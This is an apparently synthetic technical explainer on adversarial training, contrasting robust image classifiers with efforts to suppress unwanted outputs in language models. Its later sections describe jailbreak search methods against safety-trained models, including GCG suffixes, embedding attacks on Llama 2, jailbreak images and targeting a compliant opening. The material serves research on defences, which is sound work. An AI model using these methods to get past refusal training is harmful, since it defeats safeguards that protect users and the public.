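# Gradient-based optimisation to suppress undesired outputs in language models, and why it is harder than in image models

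## How do gradient methods suppress wrong outputs in image classifiers?

Adversarial training is a method for removing unwanted outputs from a neural network. It involves searching for inputs that cause an unwanted output, then training the network on those inputs until they no longer cause it. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and have since tried to apply it to language models to prevent text that developers don't want. Both the search and the training use gradients, which are easiest to follow in images.

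A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A classifier takes in an image and returns a probability for each class. The loss measures how bad that answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. We write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$.

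A gradient lists the rate at which a quantity changes with each of its variables. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, on a batch of images, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss also depends on the image, and the same computation yields $\nabla_x L$, its rate of change with respect to each pixel value. Moving the image along this second gradient while holding the weights fixed raises the loss. Often a change too small for a person to notice makes the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. An input found by such a search is called an adversarial example.

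### Why tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only a linear model to explain why such small changes have such large effects. Suppose the score for a class is $w^\top x$, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$. The score rises most when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. It then rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs.

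Take a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and let every weight have size 0.01. Allow each number to move by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The shift is

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96.$$

Each pixel value contributes about 0.0003 to the score. Random noise of the same size would have an expected effect of zero, and its typical effect would grow only with the square root of $n$, to about 0.017 here. The adversarial change has an effect about 55 times larger because the gradient supplies the signs that make all 3,072 contributions push the score in the same direction.

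Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are close enough because their builders keep them nearly linear to make them trainable. They tested this by changing the input in a single step, $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, known as the fast gradient sign method. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, this raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. They then trained the same kind of network on both clean and perturbed images, recomputing the perturbations for the current weights throughout training, and the error rate on such examples fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so exposure to noisy images in general did very little, and the improvement came from searching for bad inputs.

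### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the search and the training into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In this formula, $S$ is the set of perturbations $\delta$ that the search may try. For images, Mądry and colleagues used every $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, a set called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation in $S$ causes. The expectation averages this loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimisation chooses the weights that make the average as low as possible. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network, whatever method an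 attacker uses to search for one.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training procedure approximates it, one batch of images at a time:

1. Start from a random point in the box around each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: return any value that has left the box to the nearest permitted value.
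4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times. The result is the adversarial example $x^{\text{adv}}$.
5. Hold $x^{\text{adv}}$ fixed and change the weights by an ordinary training step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Then the next batch comes in and the search begins again, against the new weights. The repeated step with its projection is projected gradient descent (PGD). In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

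$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

It increases the loss, and is called "descent" because this is the same as descending on the negative loss. The first four steps are the inner search, and the fifth is the outer update. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, Mądry and colleagues let each value move by 8 brightness steps out of 255 and ran seven search steps of size 2. Seven such steps could move a value 14 away from its start, so the projection is needed to keep it within 8 of the original. For example, a value of 100 in the original picture always ends between 92 and 108.

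The outer update treats the adversarial example as a constant, even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because these networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD reaches only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this but pointed to their training curves, where the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

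### Why the search is good enough

Gradient methods owe much of their success in image classifiers to the fact that pixel values vary almost continuously. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and images allow such changes. Shifting pixel values by 2/255 produces another image, and the gradient there is again a usable guide to the next change.

If an image $x$ shows a horse, a copy of $x$ in which no pixel value has changed by more than 3% of its range almost always shows a horse too. The training procedure can therefore generate millions of adversarial examples and reuse the original labels, so nobody has to label them by hand.

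The search can also be short. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The many bad points inside the box are about equally bad, so one brief run does nearly as well as the best of many. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so nearly tripling the number of steps lowered accuracy by only about four points. Ten steps have since become common practice, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as a normal one. That is a large increase, but still practical for a classifier.

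Adversarial training works poorly when the search for adversarial examples is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method and the same perturbation size, it overfitted to the narrow set of examples that method produces, and PGD still defeated it. An evaluation using only the one-step attack would have missed this failure. The guarantee in the min-max formula applies to the true inner maximum, so training achieves it only to the extent that the inner search comes close to that maximum.

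### How much robustness, and at what price

Mądry and colleagues' best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest direct attack. With normal training, the same network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so the gain in robustness came with a loss of about eight points of ordinary accuracy. Small networks lost far more. Some that would have been accurate with normal training assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

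Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this price into something a developer can set. They split the error under attack into two parts, the images that the network gets wrong anyway and the images that it gets right but that lie so close to a boundary between classes that a permitted change tips them over. Their training objective, TRADES, has a term for each:

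$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big],$$

with $x'$ ranging over the box around $x$. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the answer on the clean image and the answer on its worst neighbour, and $1/\lambda$ sets how much that counts. As Zhang and colleagues raised $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On the easier MNIST digits the same sweep cost only a quarter of a point.

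It is less clear whether the conflict between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues give a toy problem in which no classifier can achieve both. Points on a line carry alternating labels in stripes exactly as wide as the permitted change. The classifier that is always right on clean points is always wrong under attack, while one that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time in either case. However, a permitted change in this problem can alter the true label, which the small box of permitted changes is meant to prevent in photographs. The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but its size for images has to be measured.

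Robustness also takes more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple model of the data that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or kind of network. Their model was a mixture of Gaussian clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that, for linear classifiers in this case, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy stays constant as $d$ grows, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows with $\sqrt{d}$. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Photographs are not Gaussian clouds, so this result does not predict how much data they require, but developers have since had to use more data to make image classifiers robust.

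The best results now come from networks that train on enormous quantities of artificial pictures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack on that model. A few of its CIFAR-10 entries, all for changes of about 8/255, show the distance covered:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the strongest known attack |
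|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network in the last row still ranked first in June, in the preprint *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). With an add-on called MeanSparse, the same network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a network with random elements and no adversarial training. That figure is from the paper's own tests, which used a protocol for randomised models, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

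The loss of clean accuracy in the table looks small, at about one point, partly because of the models being compared. The normally trained network in the first row is an ordinary one, while the leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with better-chosen baselines. On CIFAR-10 they trailed normal networks of the same or a closely related design by 7.6 points on average, and they trailed the best normal classifier, at 99.5%, by 12.0. Old and weak entries widen those average gaps, but even the ten most robust models fell 5.9 points short of the best normal classifier.

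The leading CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack, even though these are thumbnails in only ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top entry on RobustBench has 75.22% accuracy on clean images and 42.66% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that CIFAR-10 robustness would level off near 90% regardless of how much computing was used. They estimated that reaching the human level by scale alone would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

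The test itself accounts for part of that ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and the language model GPT-4 look at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Based on the answers, they classed 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, as invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed what its label claimed, and in some cases clearly showed something else. The study was small and its human judges came from the team, but it qualifies the assumption that changes within a small box leave the label correct. The assumption holds for most images, but it starts to fail when the network is robust enough that only a real change in the picture will fool it.

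Suppressing wrong outputs is easier in image classifiers than in language models, but it is still an unsolved problem. The problem is clearly defined, searching for attacks takes little compute, and the attacked images need no extra labelling. Even so, after more than a decade of work, the best networks withstand about three quarters of the attacks on the simplest colour benchmark.

### From pixels to tokens

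A language model is also a network that returns probabilities, but over tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that commonly has tens of thousands of entries or more. The model stores an embedding, a vector of real numbers, for every token, and it first replaces each token in the prompt with its embedding. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings. The one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication picks out that token's row. The model then computes with real numbers, as an image classifier does, and returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary being the next one.

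Predicting one token is therefore classification with a very long list of classes. A whole response is a chain of such predictions, each of which takes in the prompt and the tokens so far. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model is asked to name a river and its answer is three tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.9, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.5 given the first two. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, 0.36. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropy losses, which has gradients with respect to both the model's weights and the prompt's embeddings.

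Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To make the model refuse certain requests, they can pair each request with a refusal and change the weights to make the refusal more probable. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used one fixed sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that", as the right answer to every such request. Plain refusal training uses only the gradient with respect to the weights, on prompts written in advance. A different wording, or the same request followed by a string of odd tokens, may still produce the response that the training was meant to remove.

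Adversarial training adds a search for those prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues start from the min-max objective and change the aim of its inner part. For an image classifier any wrong class will do, so the search simply raises the loss on the right label. For a language model the search usually has a particular unwanted response in view. Call it $\hat{y}$. The inner search keeps the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change to the prompt that makes $\hat{y}$ most probable:

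$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta).$$

The outer update then keeps that prompt fixed and changes the weights, with a loss that falls as the refusal becomes more probable or $\hat{y}$ less so:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x + \delta^*, y, \hat{y}).$$

The inner search and the outer update can fail independently. If the inner search is poor, training removes the unwanted response only for the prompts the search found, much as one-step training left image classifiers vulnerable to PGD. If the loss in the outer update is badly chosen, training also removes useful answers to harmless requests. The outer update can be computed the same way for a language model as for a classifier, because the weights of both are real numbers. The inner search has difficulty from its first step, because tokens are discrete and can't be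 changed by a small amount such as 2/255, as pixel values can.

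## Why does a gradient say so little about which token to change?

Replacing a token moves the input at that position from one row of the embedding table to another in a single jump. The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the original row, so using it to choose a replacement means assuming that this slope holds all the way to the new row.

### The estimate and its error

Suppose the search wants a particular response, and let the loss $L$ be minus the logarithm of that response's probability, so a lower loss is a better result for the search. Write $e_{\text{old}}$ for the embedding of the current token at some position, $e_{\text{new}}$ for the embedding of a candidate, and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The predicted change in the loss is

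$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

The dot product multiplies the distance moved along each coordinate by the slope along that coordinate, and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation: it uses the slopes at the starting point and ignores how they change along the way. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to choose text edits in their 2018 method, HotFlip. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses it, but defensively, to choose which tokens to change in a model's written reasoning so that the text becomes poor material for training a copy.

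The estimate is attractive mainly because it takes little compute. One backward pass gives $g$ at every position of the prompt. Multiplying those vectors by the embedding table produces a predicted change for every token in the vocabulary at every position, without running the model on any of the altered prompts.

The estimate's largest omission is usually the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$, where $d = e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}$ is the jump and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. Doubling the jump's length doubles the predicted change but quadruples this term. The error is therefore negligible for a short enough jump, but can be larger than the predicted change for a long one.

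An example with one-dimensional embeddings shows both cases. Let the loss be $L(z) = 1 - z + z^2$. The current token A is at $z = 0$, and the vocabulary has two other tokens, B at 0.5 and C at 2. The slope at A is $-1$, so the predicted change in loss for a move to $z$ is $-z$.

| Move from A | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel-sized step, to 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0099 |
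| Swap to B, at 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Swap to C, at 2 | −2 | +2 |

The error here is exactly $z^2$, which is 1% of the prediction for the small step, 50% for B and 200% for C. A search that relied on the gradient would choose C, the only swap that makes things worse. An image search on the same curve would take a small step, recompute the slope, and repeat. It would stop at 0.5, the best point on the curve, because the slope there is zero.

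C ranks first because it is far away. The predicted change grows with distance, so ranking by gradient tends to favour distant tokens, for which the approximation is least reliable. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will probably rank highly only because they are far away.

Discreteness alone would not cause such errors. Image files also store only whole numbers, but the steps between them are so small that a search can treat the values as continuous and round them at the end with almost no loss. A vocabulary has no such scale. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests in which token embeddings did not form a smooth surface. Some tokens appeared to be isolated from the rest, and the distance between two tokens may not correspond to any difference in meaning. Restricting the search to nearby tokens could keep its estimates accurate, but it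 might leave few candidates, and there is no particular reason to expect the useful ones to be among them.

### The number of possible prompts

An accurate estimate would matter less if a computer could try every prompt. Take a stretch of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of possible sequences is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}.$$

A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $20 \times 32{,}000 = 640{,}000$ possible single-token changes. A machine that tested a thousand prompts a second could try them all in about eleven minutes, but it would have to start again after each change it accepted, because the effect of one token depends on the others. Testing every possible 20-token sequence would take about $10^{87}$ seconds.

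*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) encountered this limit on a harmless task. A reward model is a network that scores responses, and scoring every token in the vocabulary is enough to find the single token with the highest score. An exhaustive search over responses of several tokens required too much compute, so the paper used a search guided by gradients instead.

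*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the best input is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the inputs grow. The proof shows that a two-layer network can represent any formula from a standard family of hard logic puzzles, so a method that always found the best input would also solve the puzzles. However, the proof covers networks in general, and trained language models may have structure that makes them easier to search.

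Experiments on recovering lost prompts suggest that the task gets much harder as prompts get longer. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) gave a search the output probabilities a model had produced and used it to look for the exact prompt, a string of random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, a very small model with a vocabulary of 50,257, the search recovered 98.5% of five-token prompts. There are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ such prompts, and the search used at most 100,000 steps. It recovered only 13.6% of ten-token prompts. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a larger model with a vocabulary of 151,936, it recovered 100% of one-token prompts, 42.4% of five-token prompts and no ten-token prompts.

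Gradients were clearly very informative in this experiment. However, the search moved in small steps through weighted mixtures of tokens, a type of relaxation, rather than jumping from token to token, and it computed a new gradient at each step. It also had unusually rich feedback. When Skapars and colleagues supplied only the output text, without probabilities, the search recovered at most about 17% of even the shortest prompts. In one respect their task was harder than searching for unwanted responses, because only one prompt counted as correct, while many prompts may produce the same unwanted response.

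### Predicted and actual changes in language models

First-order estimates can work well in language models when the changes are small. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested them on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using eight school mathematics problems. The test was to shrink the internal vector for one token at one layer by a chosen fraction and measure how much the log-probability of the answer dropped. The median drop was within about 10% of the prediction. That result covers only the positions and layers that mattered most to the answer, and a median can hide large individual errors. The agreement is closer still for small changes to the weights. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) compared predicted and actual changes in the loss on individual tokens during training, and found a correlation close to 1.0 once the fast early fall in the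 loss had slowed.

Agreement is much worse when whole tokens are swapped. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured this in *ADAPT* using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with the harmless objective of finding prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that responds to some pattern in the text. For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier searches, drew candidate swaps from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest, and ran the model to see which swaps helped.

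The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranking, whereas accurate estimates would have put them near the top. The top ranks did have a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the gradient was a poor guide to whether a swap would help but occasionally picked out an exceptionally good one. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better-ranked tokens included more of the improvements, so the ranking had some value over that wider range. It also consistently placed many helpful swaps near the bottom, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

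Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, ran an experiment that allows a rough comparison between relying on the gradient alone and testing its suggestions. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages to raise GPT-2's prediction loss as much as possible. For each position, they used the gradient to shortlist replacements, tested every one on the model, and kept the best if it raised the loss.

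| Choice of replacement token | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 3.92 |
| Random token | 8.52 |
| The gradient's top choice | 8.91 |
| Best of the gradient's top 100, after testing | 11.65 |

The gradient's top choice beat a random token by 0.39, while the best of 100 candidates, found by running the model on each, beat a random token by 3.13. The gradient alone provided only about an eighth of that advantage. Testing five candidates instead of taking the top one added about 0.9, more than twice the top choice's gain over a random token.

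These figures come from separate runs, and the gradient-guided search rejected swaps that did not raise the loss, so the number of changed tokens may differ between rows. Random tokens also do a lot of damage in this test partly because they are hard to predict. The results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the shortlist and how much from testing, because the random control used one random token per position rather than the best of 100. Even so, they are consistent with the finding on Gemma that the gradient's first choice is often far from the best one.

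Wang and colleagues, who searched for prompts that defeat safety training, came to the harsher conclusion that token gradients were only marginally better than random choice. They also proved that the gradient's top-ranked token is the best swap under a linear approximation of the loss, just as the PGD step is the best step for images under a similar assumption. The approximation is much less accurate for tokens, however, so methods such as GCG use the gradient only to list candidates, which they then test in the model.

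Inaccurate estimates also make the outcome of a search depend on luck. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on images, searches from 100,000 starting points ended with similar losses. When Cardoso and colleagues ran a gradient-guided token search several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the strongest activation in a large collection of text. The runs ended on different prompts, some much worse than others. No single swap in the sample could improve any of them. One short search is therefore weaker evidence about a language model than about an image classifier.

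### The same network with a continuous input

Language models differ from image classifiers in many ways, so a text search might fail for some reason other than the distance between tokens. For example, the language model might be more robust. A direct test is to run the search on the same network with a continuous input.

Many models that accept pictures convert a picture into vectors and feed these to a language model alongside the text embeddings. A gradient can then be calculated back through the language model to the pixels, which, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. Carlini and colleagues tested such models in 2023. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports that changes to the image led the models to give responses that their training was meant to prevent, while the text searches of the time struggled to do so.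 Carlini and colleagues suspected that the text searches were at fault and conjectured that a better one might succeed. Zou and colleagues published a better one, GCG, later that year.

Schwinn and colleagues changed the embeddings of a text prompt directly, without using an image. They moved all the embeddings at once along the gradient and did not convert them back to real tokens. On Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model that Meta had trained to refuse certain requests, they obtained the beginning of the unwanted response for every request in their test set. This took 8.8 forward and backward passes on average, several orders of magnitude fewer than text searches needed.

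This comparison changes more than one thing. The embeddings could move any distance in any direction, whereas an image search must keep each pixel within a small range. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, a search over 20 tokens can adjust 81,920 values without limit. Some of its success must come from that freedom, and the resulting vectors don't correspond to words a user could type. The experiment shows that the network is easy to steer with a continuous input, but it doesn't show that a text prompt with the same effect exists.

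*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of tokens by studying Chameleon, a model that turns pictures as well as text into tokens. Chameleon encodes a picture as 1,024 vectors and replaces each one with an entry from a fixed list. A tiny change to the pixels usually leaves every entry the same, and a slightly larger one switches an entry to a different one. Gradients cannot pass through this step, so searching over pictures becomes a discrete problem again.

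Rando and colleagues tried to get around this by training small networks to imitate the tokenisation step smoothly. One version produced embeddings directly. Images found with it obtained unwanted responses for 70.0% of the test requests while the imitation was in place, but for none when the model's real tokenisation was restored. Another version produced weighted mixtures of tokens, and its success rate fell from 71.3% to 47.5% when the real tokenisation was restored. Its images probably kept working more often because the mixtures were already close to real tokens.

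The network and the images were the same before and after each fall, so the gap between the smooth imitation and real tokens caused the falls. However, the falls measure what happens when a finished image's vectors snap to real tokens, and a search designed for discrete image tokens from the start might do better. A text search in the same experiments, which used real tokens throughout, succeeded for 63.8% of requests. That is less than the images achieved with the imitation and more than they achieved without it. By 2024, then, a text search could come close to a continuous one on this model, but Rando and colleagues estimate that it needed nearly three times as much computation as the image search, even though it changed only 20 tokens instead of 1,024.

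### What a failed text search means

When a text search finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may be poor, and the result alone does not show which. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) give an example from text classifiers in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. One of the strongest searches then available had cut a model's accuracy on news topics from 94.2% to 10.6%. Attacks on image models routinely reached zero, so the text model could have seemed somewhat robust. But a continuous relaxation, which made better use of the gradient, cut the same model's accuracy to 2.5%, showing that most of the remaining robustness had been a weakness of the earlier search.

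An inequality expresses the general point. Every real prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so a search that may use any embeddings has at least as many options as one limited to tokens. For prompts of a fixed length,

$$\min_{\text{any embeddings}} L \;\le\; \min_{\text{real tokens}} L \;\le\; L(\text{best prompt found}).$$

The middle quantity determines whether users can obtain the unwanted response by typing. A text search gives only the value on the right, which may be far above it. A successful text search shows that the model is vulnerable, but if the search fails, the true minimum could still be low. A successful embedding search shows that the value on the left is low, which leaves the middle one undetermined. A proof that the left-hand value is high would rule out every text prompt of that length. A failed embedding search is not such a proof, but it is more informative than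 a failed text search because embedding searches are easier.

Schwinn and colleagues warned that language model research could repeat a pattern from image classifiers, where later tests showed that most new defences were flawed, often using attacks that already existed when the defences appeared. The risk is greater for text because the standard searches for attacks are weaker. A weak search also undermines adversarial training, as the one-step method did for images. Partly for this reason, some developers train on perturbed embeddings, where the inner search is strong and needs little compute, even though the perturbed inputs are no longer text.

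## What counts as a small change, and as a wrong output, when both are text?

Even if tokens could change gradually, as pixels do, a search for adversarial prompts would still need a set of permitted changes (the $S$ in the min-max objective) and a definition of a wrong output. For an image classifier, each pixel may change by at most a small amount, and a wrong output is any label except the correct one. Both are harder to define for text.

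### Small edits and small changes in meaning

A tiny change to a picture almost never changes its correct label, but a small edit to a text can. Guo and colleagues point out that inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. Two questions can also differ in almost every word and still have the same answer, as with "What do you get when you mix red and yellow?" and "Name the result of combining blood's colour with a lemon's."

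*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) examined attacks on sentiment classifiers, which label reviews as positive or negative. An adversarial image has to fool the network and look like the original, but an adversarial text also has to read naturally, and its original label must still be correct. Without the last requirement the task is trivial, because replacing "amazing" with "awful" changes the classifier's answer to one that is correct for the new text. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate the output of six attack methods, and found that most of the methods fooled the classifiers but often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the label. On short film reviews, one method cut a classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1% by changing a single word. The drop in accuracy doesn't measure how many of the altered reviews still expressed the original opinion.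 Training a classifier on reviews that no longer did, with their old labels, would teach it mistakes.

Researchers have tried several sets of permitted changes for text, and each leaves something out:

| Permitted changes | What the search varies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits and synonym swaps | A few characters or words | Can alter the meaning, and miss most rewordings |
| Added suffix | A fixed number of tokens after the original prompt | Leaves the original wording as it was |
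| Paraphrases | The whole wording | Nobody can list them all, so a model has to generate a sample |
| Embedding ball | Every embedding, up to a set distance | Most points in it correspond to no text |

*MIXAT* (2025) treats the last three as versions of the same inner search that differ only in the set of permitted changes. The choice of set greatly affects what training achieves. In tests on Zephyr-7B, an open model, rewordings obtained unwanted responses for 87.5% of the requests before adversarial training, and suffixes found by GCG did so for 85%. Training on rewordings alone cut the success rate of rewordings to 2.5%, but that of GCG suffixes only to 55%. One version of training on embedding perturbations alone cut the rates to 25% for rewordings and 12.5% for GCG suffixes. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of only about 40 requests, but the gap between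 2.5% and 55% is too wide to be noise.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that score or rank text. Training against either word swaps or inserted passages did not reliably protect the models against the other. Reward models were a partial exception, since training them against insertions also protected them fairly well against swaps.

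The embedding ball is popular mainly because it is convenient. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) acknowledges that texts with similar numerical features can differ in meaning, but still uses a ball around those features as a shortcut, alongside paraphrases from a language model. Anyone can check what the radius of the box means for images by looking at the pictures, but a radius in embedding space can't be interpreted this way. We therefore learn little about which prompts are safe from a claim that a model is robust within that radius.

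### From the same answer to no unwanted answer

Much of this difficulty comes from trying to preserve the meaning of the prompt. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain that safety training for language models has a different goal. Adversarial training for classifiers aims at label invariance, which means giving the same answer for nearby inputs:

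$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S.$$

For language models the aim is output safety, which means producing no unwanted text whatever the prompt. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if a response $y$ contains unwanted content and 0 otherwise. The requirement is then

$$h(y) = 0 \quad \text{for every response } y \text{ to any prompt } x.$$

Suppose a developer wants a model never to name the colour orange. The model fails if it names the colour in response to any prompt, whether that prompt is a sensible question, its negation or a string of nonsense. Hu and colleagues therefore treat prompts as triggers for unwanted responses, and allow the search to change what a prompt means. In training, they set the radius of the embedding ball to infinity and limited the search only by its number of steps. This wouldn't make sense for an image classifier, because an unlimited change can turn a picture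 of a horse into a picture of a ship.

Output safety removes the need to define a small change, but it creates two other problems. First, every possible prompt is now a permitted input, so any training procedure covers only a tiny fraction of them. Hu and colleagues favour prompts that would plausibly accompany an unwanted response in natural language, arguing that limited training should focus on likely triggers. Second, a model that refuses everything meets the requirement perfectly. Developers have to add a term for useful answers because output safety doesn't include one, whereas the image objective already includes the correct label for every picture.

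The definition of $h$ also takes some care, because whether a response is harmful can depend on the request. "Yes" is harmless by itself, but in reply to "Is it orange?" it gives away the colour. Hu and colleagues define $h$ on the response alone, whereas *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) defines it on the request and the response together, as $h(x, y)$. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks and defences for language models is making no progress, partly because of this sort of vagueness, since a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure.

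### One fixed response as a stand-in for many

A CIFAR-10 classifier has nine wrong answers for each picture. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about $10^{225}$ different responses of 50 tokens, and a vast number of them name the colour orange. The model also samples its responses, so the same prompt can produce different ones. The natural measure of failure is therefore the total probability of all the unwanted responses, which is the same as the expected value of $h$:

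$$P(\text{unwanted} \mid x) = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, h(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(x, y)\big].$$

Akhondzadeh and colleagues replace the loss in the min-max objective with this quantity. It matters even when the probability is small, because a prompt with a 1% chance of producing an unwanted response will produce at least one in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. When they sampled Llama 3 8B repeatedly on harmful requests with no alteration, they obtained unwanted responses for 37% of the requests.

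No computer can add up $10^{225}$ terms, so most searches maximise the probability of one fixed response, usually just the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, the colour is" in the colour example. The model can compute the probability of a given text in a single forward pass, the result has a gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings, and nobody has to generate or judge any responses. Researchers hope that a model that has begun to comply will continue.

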